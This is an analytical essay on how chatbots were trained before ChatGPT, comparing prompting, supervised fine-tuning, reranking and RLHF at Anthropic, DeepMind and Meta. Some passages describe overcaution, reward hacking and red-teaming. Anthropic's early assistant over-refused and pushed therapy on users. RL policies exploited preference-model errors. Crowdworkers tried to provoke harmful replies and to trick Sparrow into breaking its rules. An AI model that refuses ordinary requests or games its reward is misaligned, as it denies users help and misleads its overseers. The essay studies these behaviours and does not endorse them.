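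However, size is a poor guide to a base model's quality, and OPT-175B was weak for its size. Taylor and colleagues asked several models to write out 434 well-known equations. OPT got 8.9% right, text-davinci-002 49.0% and Galactica 68.2%. The prompts were unfinished sentences, such as "The formula for Bessel's differential equation is:", which a base model can complete without instruction training. Most of the gap between OPT and text-davinci-002 therefore probably came from their base models, as Paul Christiano's explanation of earlier chatbots' failures would predict. On multiple-choice math questions, OPT scored 26.7%, barely better than guessing, while DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 35.7% with less than half as many parameters.

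BlenderBot 3's training examples also held it back. More than a quarter of them trained it to find an answer in a document, and many of the rest were small talk or role-play, including conversations from a medieval fantasy game. A supervised model trained on the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers sent might have done much better, even if it were also built on OPT, so BlenderBot 3's failure is not a fair test of supervised training in general.

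Galactica's failure is harder to attribute to a weak base model, because it reproduced more equations correctly than text-davinci-002. Its lack of fine-tuning may have hurt it, but its purpose probably mattered more. ChatGPT, released two weeks later, also wrote convincing falsehoods, but the public forgave them. OpenAI had warned users about these falsehoods and offered ChatGPT for all kinds of tasks, many of which don't depend on facts. Meta had offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, and made-up references defeated that purpose. Pineau said that people had treated a research project as a product they could use to write their papers.

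On Character.AI, a fictional Sherlock Holmes could invent a case without misleading anyone, and a user who found him dull could switch to Einstein. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, still worried that such realistic dialogue could spread misinformation, but the service avoided a withdrawal like Galactica's. Its early traffic is evidence that some people wanted to talk to a chatbot for fun before ChatGPT. They judged it as entertainment, which a chatbot can provide without being a good general assistant.

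## Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow, trained with human feedback

While Meta was fine-tuning BlenderBot 3 on good examples, Anthropic and DeepMind were training chatbots with RLHF. The public could not use either company's chatbot before ChatGPT, so the evidence about them comes mostly from tests with paid raters. Those tests show how the effects of RLHF change as the base model grows and how RLHF compares with simpler training on the same base model, which the public launches could not show.

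### A prompt for a general assistant

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, began with the simplest method, prompting. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) tested how far prompting could turn a base model into an assistant for any task that people can do in writing.

Anthropic's researchers wanted the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details when it needs them. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, and doesn't imply that it can do things it can't, such as book a flight. A harmless one avoids offensive language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts like building a bomb. They acknowledged that these aims can conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful.

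Anthropic's prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two researchers wrote it without much planning. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behavior, apparently because it did not fit the character the prompt set up.

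Askell and colleagues tried the prompt on seven base models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It made the small models worse at Python programming tests and the two largest better. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, but with it, toxicity seemed to fall as model size increased.

Contractors also chatted with pairs of prompted models and made about 6,000 choices between their replies. The contractors' preference for larger models grew steadily up to 13 billion parameters, but they hardly distinguished the 13-billion model from the 52-billion one. The researchers doubted that the two were equally good and suspected that the contractors, who had little training and an incentive to finish quickly, could not see the difference. The same problem could affect the comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 that Paul Christiano relied on.

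### Training the prompt into the model

A long prompt adds computation to every conversation because the model has to process it each time. The 4,600-word prompt also probably took up about three quarters of the limit on how much text Anthropic's models could process at once.

Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations would remove the need for a prompt, but it affects the model differently from prompting. Askell and colleagues illustrated this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that is given the list as a prompt assigns a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but this doesn't lead it to begin its next text with 64.

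They therefore used a method they called context distillation, which trains a copy of the model to behave as if it still saw the prompt. Training makes this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

- $C$ is the prompt, and $X$ is a piece of text from a large collection, such as the one used for pre-training.
- $p_0(X\mid C)$ is the probability that the original model gives to $X$ after reading the prompt.
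- $p_\theta(X)$ is the probability that the copy gives to $X$ without the prompt, and $\theta$ stands for the copy's parameters.
- $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that RLHF uses to penalize drift. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

The copy learns to match the original model's predictions, so nobody writes or ranks answers beyond the fourteen conversations. Contractors preferred the model with the real prompt 53% of the time, which suggests that distillation lost very little. Anthropic started RLHF from the distilled model, whereas OpenAI had started from a model fine-tuned on written demonstrations.

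### Imitation and ranking

Askell and colleagues also compared models trained to imitate good examples with preference models, measuring how often each kind picked the right option from a set. Preference models did much better on tasks where quality varies by degree, such as writing summaries, but the two did about equally well where an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests.

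Most chatbot replies are better or worse by degrees, so this seems to support Oliver Habryka's view that supervised training gives up something important. The support is only indirect, because recognizing a good reply is different from writing one. The researchers expected that a model that could recognize good replies would learn to write them once they added reinforcement learning, but they had not yet tested this.

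They had more success reducing the amount of human feedback they needed. Before training a preference model on people's judgments, they trained it on free public data that already recorded preferences: posts on Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer websites) and Reddit, and vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had quickly reversed. The preference model then learned more from each human comparison. Christiano had predicted that RLHF would get easier as developers needed fewer new judgments.

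### Collecting the comparisons

In April 2022, Anthropic reported the results of training the assistant with RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers asked a 52-billion-parameter model for help with anything they liked. At each turn they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there.

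In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from the model, such as help planning a bank robbery or abusive language. They picked the more harmful of the two replies so that they could pursue a weakness once they had found it. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

Anthropic gathered its human feedback data in three stages, with better models writing the replies at each stage. In the second stage, the system usually generated sixteen replies at a time and used a preference model to pick the ones to show.

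| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Context-distilled model with reranking | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models | 22,000 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Anthropic did not need a large workforce to collect this data. About twenty crowdworkers produced some 80% of it. Anthropic was only about a year old at the time, and a company the size of Google or Meta could easily have paid for as much.

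Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choice of reply only about 63% of the time. Crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful.

The preference models similarly overrated replies that looked thorough. In one test, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the other, it confidently explains the system but puts the total number of electors at 270, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The preference models scored the wrong explanation much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, and they pointed out that the preference models had been trained only on replies from language models, which might explain the mistake.

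### Reinforcement learning without written examples

Bai and colleagues then trained the context-distilled model with PPO against the preference model's scores. They skipped the supervised stage, so their crowdworkers didn't have to write example answers. The training used 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model generated from about ten good human requests at a time. The two sets of prompts worked about equally well.

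A model trained this way can learn to exploit its preference model's mistakes. To measure this, the researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They used one to train the assistant and the other only to check it. The two gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign that part of the apparent improvement wasn't real. Larger preference models were less prone to this problem. Anthropic's had up to 52 billion parameters, while those OpenAI used for InstructGPT had at most 6 billion.

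The researchers also noticed a regularity. For much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence from the starting model:

$$r(\pi) - r(\pi_0) \approx k\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model partway through training, $r$ is the average score from the preference model, and $k$ is a constant. Doubling the gain in score therefore takes about four times the divergence. This is expected while the changes to the model are small, because a change of size $\delta$ alters the score in proportion to $\delta$ and the divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$.

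According to the paper, reranking produces a similar curve. Bai and colleagues therefore suggested that RLHF, in this range, may mostly make a model concentrate on replies it could already have given and teach it few new skills. They called the question subtle and "perhaps ill-defined". If so, a company that used reranking, as Google did with LaMDA, already had much of the benefit of RLHF.

### Weekly updates with fresh data

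A preference model trained mostly on mediocre replies is bad at distinguishing good replies from very good ones. Reinforcement learning soon produces replies in that range, so the model's scores become unreliable as the assistant improves. Bai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers talk to the newest version of the assistant, added the workers' choices to the data, and trained new preference models and assistants on the expanded data. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks.

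Crowdworkers' choices were harder to predict in the later comparisons. The final preference model predicted them correctly 74% of the time when the context-distilled model had written the replies, 70% of the time for reranked replies, and 67% of the time for replies from RLHF models.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants from the weekly updates, but those assistants had also trained on more data and with better settings. To control for this, the researchers trained one assistant on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three stages, keeping everything else identical. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second, so the quality of the replies being compared mattered as well as the number of comparisons. This favors whichever developer already has the better chatbot, but Anthropic gained that advantage with hired crowdworkers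 and no public product.

### How model size changed the result

RLHF made small models worse at standard academic tests but improved the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all of them. Bai and colleagues warned that testing only small models could mislead researchers about the method. In Google's earlier FLAN work, instruction tuning had also helped only the largest models. Laboratories without a large base model would have had little reason to be impressed by either method.

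The gains for the large models were modest. A 52-billion-parameter model that had first trained on Python code improved further at programming after RLHF, although nobody had collected feedback about code. A short prompt with a couple of solved examples improved it slightly more.

Crowdworkers judged the conversations more favorably. Anthropic hired professional writers to write good replies, and crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers advised caution about this figure because nobody was trying to make the assistant fail and the conversations may not resemble real work.

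### Helpful or harmless

Early versions of the assistant overreacted to every slightly sensitive message in the same way. They recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Declining to answer usually scores well on a harmful request, and a model can learn to do it quickly. Being helpful takes longer to learn, so the assistant became excessively cautious before it became useful. Preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance on the other kind, since a refusal is usually the better reply to someone planning a bank robbery but the worse one to someone who wants help with a cover letter.

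Anthropic avoided much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage. The conflict also affected larger preference models less. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

Anthropic's researchers wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They could not train this behavior with their data because crowdworkers had always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply. The comparisons therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few of how to handle a hostile user well after the first exchange.

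This counts against Habryka's argument that RLHF gives developers more control. The method let Anthropic train for something as broad as harmlessness, but the first chatbot it produced told people to seek therapy. Christiano had said that example answers give finer control, and a few hundred well-written replies to hostile users might have corrected this. Bai and colleagues instead planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in such conversations.

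RLHF also did not make the assistant safe unless safety was part of the feedback. Crowdworkers could provoke harmful responses far more easily from an assistant trained only on helpfulness comparisons than from one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up paper, published the month after ChatGPT's release, describes the second assistant as significantly more harmless. What the raters judge therefore matters as much as the algorithm, which is also why InstructGPT could become more toxic when asked to.

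Anthropic also tried a cruder safeguard. Bai and colleagues measured how much the network's internal activity on a new prompt differed from its activity on ordinary requests for help. Given one harmful prompt and one ordinary one, this measure identified the harmful prompt about 85% of the time without any harmful examples to learn from, and about 94% of the time with ten. Such a filter needs little computation and no reinforcement learning. At that accuracy, though, it would either miss some harmful requests or block a fair number of harmless ones, and it would not catch bad replies to harmless requests.

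The main tests compared Anthropic's RLHF assistants with one another and with the context-distilled model. They did not include a model fine-tuned on conversations written by people, so they can't show how close such a model would have come to the RLHF assistants. DeepMind's work on Sparrow did include a supervised model.

### DeepMind's earlier systems

DeepMind had also started with a prompt. In December 2021 it described Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, and a version prompted to act as a polite, knowledgeable assistant. The researchers then used supervised learning to fine-tune Gopher on existing dialogue from the web. Raters showed no preference between the prompted and fine-tuned versions after about 1,400 ratings.

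Gopher still made up facts. In March 2022, DeepMind presented GopherCite, which supports each answer with a quotation from a web page or other document. As *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) explains in its conclusion, a program checks that the quotation matches the source word for word, and people judge whether it supports the answer.

DeepMind trained a reward model on those judgments and used it both to rerank answers and to train Gopher with reinforcement learning. GopherCite could decline to answer if even its best answer scored poorly. Raters judged 80% of its answers to be high quality on one set of factual questions, and 67% on a set that called for longer explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when it skipped the one-third of questions with the lowest-scoring answers. GopherCite answered single questions and did not hold conversations.

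DeepMind therefore had a working RLHF system at about the time OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper, six months before DeepMind announced Sparrow. One of the researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had previously worked at OpenAI.

### Sparrow's rules and evidence

DeepMind announced Sparrow in September 2022, extending what it had learned from GopherCite to conversation and safety. The Decoder reported that DeepMind regarded Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept. Its base model was Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on far more text and performs better. DeepMind first gave Chinchilla a prompt describing and demonstrating a good assistant. The prompted model wrote the first replies for people to judge and was the baseline for later comparisons.

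Anthropic had let its crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, whereas DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, including rules against making threats, insulting people, giving medical advice and claiming to be human. In one of the two tasks, participants received a rule and tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it. Raters then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

Asking about one rule at a time makes the judgment easier. Two people may disagree about whether a reply is harmful in general but agree that it contains medical advice. Developers can also see which rules the chatbot breaks most often. A data scientist interviewed by VentureBeat objected that a fixed rule can be right in most cases and still fail in rare and sensitive ones. Irving told the same outlet that he hoped to have many more rules eventually, probably with a few general ones at the top and more detailed ones below.

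In the other task, participants chatted with the system and chose the reply they liked best from several options. Some replies came with evidence. For these, the model wrote a search query, a program sent it to Google and returned a short passage from one of the results, and the model used that passage to write its reply. Participants saw the passage beside the reply, so they could check a factual claim without looking it up themselves.

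DeepMind trained two kinds of reward model on these judgments:

- The preference model scores a reply together with any evidence shown beside it.
- The rule model reads the conversation together with the text of one rule and estimates the probability that the reply follows that rule. The same network can check all the rules, because the rule is part of its input.

### Training Sparrow

In the first stage of training, which was supervised, DeepMind fine-tuned Chinchilla on replies from the collected conversations that participants had preferred or that raters had judged to follow the rules. A model had written these replies, so DeepMind avoided the cost of hiring people to write whole conversations.

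DeepMind then trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning, using advantage actor-critic, an algorithm slightly older than the PPO that OpenAI and Anthropic used for the same purpose. The reward for each reply was its preference score plus its average score on the rules, minus penalties for length and formatting errors.

Much of the training used self-play, in which the model writes both sides of a conversation. For example, given a human's question about the moon landing, the model answers as Sparrow and receives a reward. It then writes a follow-up as the user, perhaps asking how long the journey took, and answers that too. One human question can thus grow into a long conversation. DeepMind mixed these conversations with real ones and with questions that another language model had written to provoke rule violations.

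### Choosing among eight replies

Sparrow also used reranking after training. For each message it generated eight candidate replies, four of them after a web search and four without one, and showed the user the candidate with the highest value of this score:

$$R_{\text{rerank}}(s\mid c) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{pr}}(s\mid c)}}{e^{R_{\text{pr}}(s\mid c)} + e^{\bar{R}_{\text{pr}}}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}(s\mid c)\right)^{1/n}$$

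- $s$ is a candidate reply, and $c$ is the conversation so far.
- $R_{\text{pr}}(s\mid c)$ is the preference model's score for the reply, and $\bar{R}_{\text{pr}}$ is that model's average score on a fixed set of replies.
- $R_{\text{rule}_i}(s\mid c)$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule number $i$, and $n$ is the number of rules.

The score is the probability that a person would prefer this reply to an average one, multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule. With $n$ rules, the geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product of those probabilities.

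With many rules, the geometric mean only slightly lowers the score of a reply that is likely to break one of them. Suppose a parent asks how much medicine to give a feverish six-year-old. One candidate reply states a dose. It scores 2 points above average on preference, but has only a 10% chance of following the rule against medical advice and a 99% chance of following each of the other 22 rules. Its total is 0.88 × 0.90, or 0.79. A second candidate suggests calling a doctor. It scores 1 point above average and has a 99% chance of following each rule, so its total is 0.73 × 0.99, or 0.72. The first reply wins despite its 90% chance of breaking the rule against medical advice.

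These numbers are invented. Reinforcement learning may have made such replies rare before reranking. LaMDA's safety threshold would probably have excluded the first reply before ranking.

### How often Sparrow broke its rules

Participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind (2022) wrote that the original prompted model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which means in about a fifth to a quarter of attempts.

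This is a large improvement in the kind of failure that Habryka thought mattered most to companies, but it is the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reranking. The 8% also can't be compared with the results for LaMDA or BlenderBot 3 under provocation, since each company defined bad replies differently and used different methods to provoke them. And a chatbot that fails in about one of every twelve determined attempts would still have given journalists many bad replies to report.

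DeepMind's researchers also found that Sparrow could follow its rules and still show biases that appear only across many conversations. Raters judged one conversation at a time, so they could miss these biases. For example, a model that usually describes doctors as men and nurses as women may not break a rule in any single reply.

### Three methods on one base model

DeepMind also tested what each stage of training contributed, with Chinchilla as the base model for every version. On factual questions, raters checked whether each answer was plausible and whether the evidence shown with it supported the answer. All three versions below chose the best of eight candidates:

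| Training method | Answers both plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76% |
| RLHF | 78% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for five of the seven points between prompting (71%) and RLHF (78%). The remaining two could easily be chance. By the usual statistical standard, a test needs about 7,000 rated answers per method to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 76% and 78%, and DeepMind's test was much smaller. Detecting the difference between 71% and 78% takes about 600 per method. For factual answers with evidence, DeepMind's figures are consistent with Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

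RLHF had a clearer advantage in the other tests. The version with both RLHF and reranking did best when participants chose their preferred reply and when they tried to make the chatbot break its rules. This is close to one commenter's guess in the LessWrong discussion that RLHF mainly prevents bad answers.

Even the supervised version depended on human feedback. DeepMind had fine-tuned it on replies that people had already judged, and a preference model and a rule model chose among its eight candidate replies. The 76% therefore measures how well a chatbot can do without reinforcement learning when its developer has already built the reward models. A company that had never worked on human feedback would have had neither the reranking nor the selected examples. It could have paid people to write good conversations instead, as OpenAI later did for ChatGPT, but DeepMind did not test a model trained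 that way.

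## Whether others would have developed RLHF without OpenAI

Of the six systems that other groups built before ChatGPT, only Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow used RLHF, and both projects included people who had worked on the method at OpenAI. That makes it hard to tell whether RLHF would have spread without OpenAI, so the evidence has to come from who built each system, what they borrowed, and what researchers elsewhere had already tried.

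### People who moved between laboratories

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues had three authors at OpenAI (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) and three at DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg). Brown and Amodei also worked on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* in 2019, and later helped found Anthropic. Anthropic's April 2022 paper on its RLHF assistant has 31 authors, including Brown and Amodei. Eight of the 31 had also co-written OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Anthropic's assistant continued OpenAI's research at another company.

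It is less clear whether DeepMind would have developed RLHF without OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started its larger team on fine-tuning language models in 2018, and later moved to DeepMind. He is the last author and one of three supervisors of the Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The paper also followed OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries in repeatedly collecting ratings and retraining the model.

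However, DeepMind had worked on the method before Irving arrived. Leike, Martic and Legg, the three DeepMind researchers on the 2017 paper, and three others wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems with reward models. Leike then moved to OpenAI and took over Christiano's team at the start of 2021. None of the three DeepMind researchers is among Sparrow's 34 authors, so Irving's arrival probably contributed more to Sparrow than DeepMind's part in the 2017 paper did.

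| System | RLHF? | Independent of OpenAI's RLHF research? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | No | Probably | Google extended its own earlier chatbot, Meena |
| FLAN | No | Probably | Google used public datasets and published before InstructGPT |
| T0 | No | Probably | BigScience used public datasets and volunteers' templates |
| BlenderBot 3 | No | Mostly | Meta had its own line of research on feedback, though it could read OpenAI's papers by then |
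| Anthropic's assistant | Yes | No | Two authors of the 2017 paper took part |
| Sparrow | Yes | Partly | DeepMind helped invent the method, but a former leader of OpenAI's team supervised the project |

The first four systems show that other groups could build parts of a chatbot on their own. None of these systems used RLHF, so they are not evidence that anyone else discovered it.

### Robots and games

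The idea of learning a reward model from a person's ratings predates OpenAI. In 2009, Knox and Stone published TAMER, a method in which a person watches a software agent and rewards or criticizes it as it acts. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains that the agent learns to predict the person's rewards and then chooses actions with a high predicted total reward. People react with a delay, so another part of the program matches each reaction to the action that prompted it.

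TAMER already had a reward model, but its researchers applied it to much simpler tasks than those in the 2017 paper. Two projects from 2012 came closer to OpenAI's method. Akrour and colleagues used the same basic approach of learning a reward function from human preferences and then optimizing it, but their continuous tasks had only four degrees of freedom and they designed the features by hand. Wilson and colleagues compared short clips of behavior, as OpenAI later did, but used simulated feedback instead of human judgments.

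Christiano and colleagues acknowledged these predecessors and presented their contribution as scaling up the earlier work. They used deep neural networks, their simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Christiano had considered using simulated feedback too, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

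Three months after the OpenAI paper, *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the older TAMER method to deep networks. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling video game, and every agent ended up scoring at least as well as its trainer. Three months is a short time for a project like this, so others were probably already combining deep networks with human ratings when OpenAI published. None of this work involved language.

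### Conversation and translation

Facebook's researchers had trained a simple chatbot on human feedback even earlier. For *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues hired people online to ask a bot questions about movies and react to its answers. A correct answer could earn a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

They compared two ways of learning from these rewards. In one, the bot trained only on the answers that had earned a reward, much as OpenAI later trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers. In the other, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called REINFORCE also used the wrong answers. The bot was much simpler than a modern chatbot because it picked answers from a fixed list. It also had no reward model to stand in for the teachers, so the researchers needed new human feedback to train it on new answers.

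Jason Weston was the last author of both this paper and the BlenderBot 3 paper. Meta therefore had a senior researcher who had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback almost six years before BlenderBot 3, yet his team trained that chatbot with supervised learning. Meta had also reported that its Director method did better than reward-based learning. Evidently, a laboratory could know about the idea and have the skill to try it without adopting it.

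Translation researchers began with ratings generated by a program. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) found that a translation system could learn from such ratings even when they were noisy. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used ratings from people. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings and used its predictions as the reward. This improved the translations by a little over one point on the 100-point BLEU scale.

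Before that experiment, an attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of an e-commerce site had given to translated product titles had failed. Kreutzer and colleagues blamed unreliable ratings. A company could easily have drawn the wrong lesson and given up on human ratings. The later success was also not fully independent of OpenAI, because the paper cites the 2017 work, along with TAMER.

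*Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) used imitation first and then reinforcement learning from users' feedback, the order of training that later became standard. Human judges rated the result as better, but the system was built to complete specific tasks and was not a general chatbot.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT trained chatbots for open-ended conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They collected people's conversations with more than 40 chat models over several months, and rewarded signs that a person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment and longer chats. They avoided explicit ratings because they thought asking people to press a button did not scale. Their models were also recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer.

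Jaques and her collaborators nevertheless supplied part of OpenAI's method, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's paper, credited them for it.

### A near-discovery in Germany and Israel

The strongest evidence of independent discovery is *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University. They trained a reward model on existing human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train summarization systems with reinforcement learning. The paper appeared in September 2019, the same month OpenAI reported its first full result with text.

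Their best reward model learned from pairs of summaries, using the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model. That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, so neither group had to invent it.

The researchers then trained the same summarization system twice, once with the learned reward and once with the overlap score ROUGE. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles. The system trained with the learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, and the one trained with ROUGE did so for 15%. The learned reward required far less human writing than the usual supervised training, which relied on about 287,000 pairs of articles and reference summaries.

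Böhm and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, but they cite Kreutzer's work on translation, which does, so the idea could have reached them indirectly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes their project as concurrent.

Böhm and colleagues were still some way from an RLHF chatbot. They used reinforcement learning only to choose which sentences to take from an article, and in one of their systems a separate supervised model rephrased those sentences. They left the language model inside their reward model unchanged, partly because fine-tuning it would have taken too much computing. OpenAI, by contrast, fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write the text itself, and used 60,000 human comparisons for summaries. But Böhm and colleagues did suggest applying their method to dialogue.

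### The argument that RLHF was bound to come

Christiano's case that others would have developed RLHF depends on three premises: the idea was available, the incentive to use it was growing, and other teams could do the work.

Research outside OpenAI strongly supports the first premise. By the end of 2019, researchers elsewhere had published reward models trained on human ratings, the formula for learning from comparisons, and a penalty for drifting from the original model. They had also used reinforcement learning to train systems for language tasks. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it was unrealistic to hope RLHF would go unused simply because nobody had thought of it.

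The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Better language models made good answers more valuable, as Christiano expected, but a company also had to believe that RLHF would improve the answers enough to justify the cost. Before 2017, many researchers doubted that expensive human evaluations were practical, and in 2019 the MIT group still thought that explicit ratings did not scale. OpenAI's InstructGPT was strong evidence against these doubts. Without it, another company would have had to pay for tens of thousands of comparisons with less reason to expect a return.

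Other labs had capable teams, including Weston's group at Meta. The Sparrow paper had 33 authors besides Irving, so DeepMind had many other people who could do this kind of work. Google had already collected human ratings of LaMDA's replies and trained a model to predict them, so it mainly lacked the reinforcement-learning step.

Together, the premises make a good case that someone would eventually have developed RLHF for chatbots, but they don't show when. Google and Meta had the idea, the teams and some commercial reason to use the method, but neither had released or described an RLHF chatbot by the time ChatGPT came out.

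### Anthropic and Schulman's team

Oliver Habryka used this absence to argue that RLHF wasn't inevitable. The author lists support his decision to leave Anthropic out of the count.

But his test, which requires an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's work, is hard to pass after 2017. Once a method is published, other researchers have no reason to rediscover it, and a laboratory that adopts it will naturally cite the people who published it. OpenAI also released some of its code in 2019. People who wanted to work on RLHF had a good reason to join OpenAI, which would have left fewer elsewhere. The lack of a fully independent project between 2020 and 2022 is therefore weak evidence that nobody else could have invented the method.

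Habryka's point applies even more strongly to the adoption of RLHF. Google and Meta could have copied the method from OpenAI's papers, but they trained LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 without it. If companies were slow to use RLHF after OpenAI had shown that it worked, they would probably have been slower without that demonstration.

Christiano replied that John Schulman's team would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka called this comparison unimpressive. He thought Schulman cared about safety and would have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

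Their guesses about Schulman's motives are hard to check, and his later work can't confirm or refute them. He was the last author of OpenAI's 2021 paper on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web and was also trained with human feedback, and he co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. By the time of ChatGPT he had worked on RLHF alongside people from Christiano's old team, so his record doesn't show what he would have done without that team. His own team was also part of OpenAI, so it would have done no RLHF research if OpenAI had done none.

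### Eventually, or by 2022

The claim that someone else would have developed RLHF without OpenAI is well supported. Böhm and colleagues developed nearly the whole method in 2019, apparently without starting from OpenAI's paper, and saw dialogue as a possible use. RLHF would have failed to reach chatbots only if every laboratory had ignored this work while language models became much more capable and valuable.

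There is much less evidence that someone else would have developed RLHF by 2022. The only outside laboratories known to have trained chatbots with RLHF by then had hired people who had worked on it at OpenAI. The engineering also took time. Irving's team formed in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019, but InstructGPT did not appear until January 2022. Christiano recalled that his early timetables for language models were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Some of that time went into building tools for large language models, which a later team could have built faster.

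The answer also depends on what the hypothetical leaves out. If OpenAI had never existed, its researchers would have worked somewhere else. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, before he joined OpenAI full-time, and Irving already considered language models the most important place to apply it. DeepMind would have been an obvious place for them to work, and in that case an RLHF chatbot by 2022 is quite plausible.

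If the same people had instead stayed at OpenAI and worked on other things, DeepMind would still have been the best candidate to develop RLHF, because Leike, Martic and Legg were already interested in reward models. But they had published no language model trained on human feedback by the time Leike left for OpenAI. In this scenario, it seems less likely than not that DeepMind or anyone else would have built an RLHF chatbot by the end of 2022.

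## Whether supervised training alone would have been enough

If nobody outside OpenAI was likely to have an RLHF chatbot by the end of 2022, any usable chatbot they had by then would have needed simpler training. People who say supervised training was enough can mean different things. Some might mean that developers needed only good example answers, not human ratings. Others might mean that developers needed ratings but not reinforcement learning, because they could use the ratings to pick training examples or choose among replies. Still others might accept that reinforcement learning helped but say the gain was modest.

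Paul Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. Such a model would need no ratings, since people could simply write the conversations. But his main evidence was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained partly on highly rated answers. Google had also relied on ratings for LaMDA. These two models show how far a developer could get without reinforcement learning, but because both used ratings, they don't show whether it could have done as well without them.

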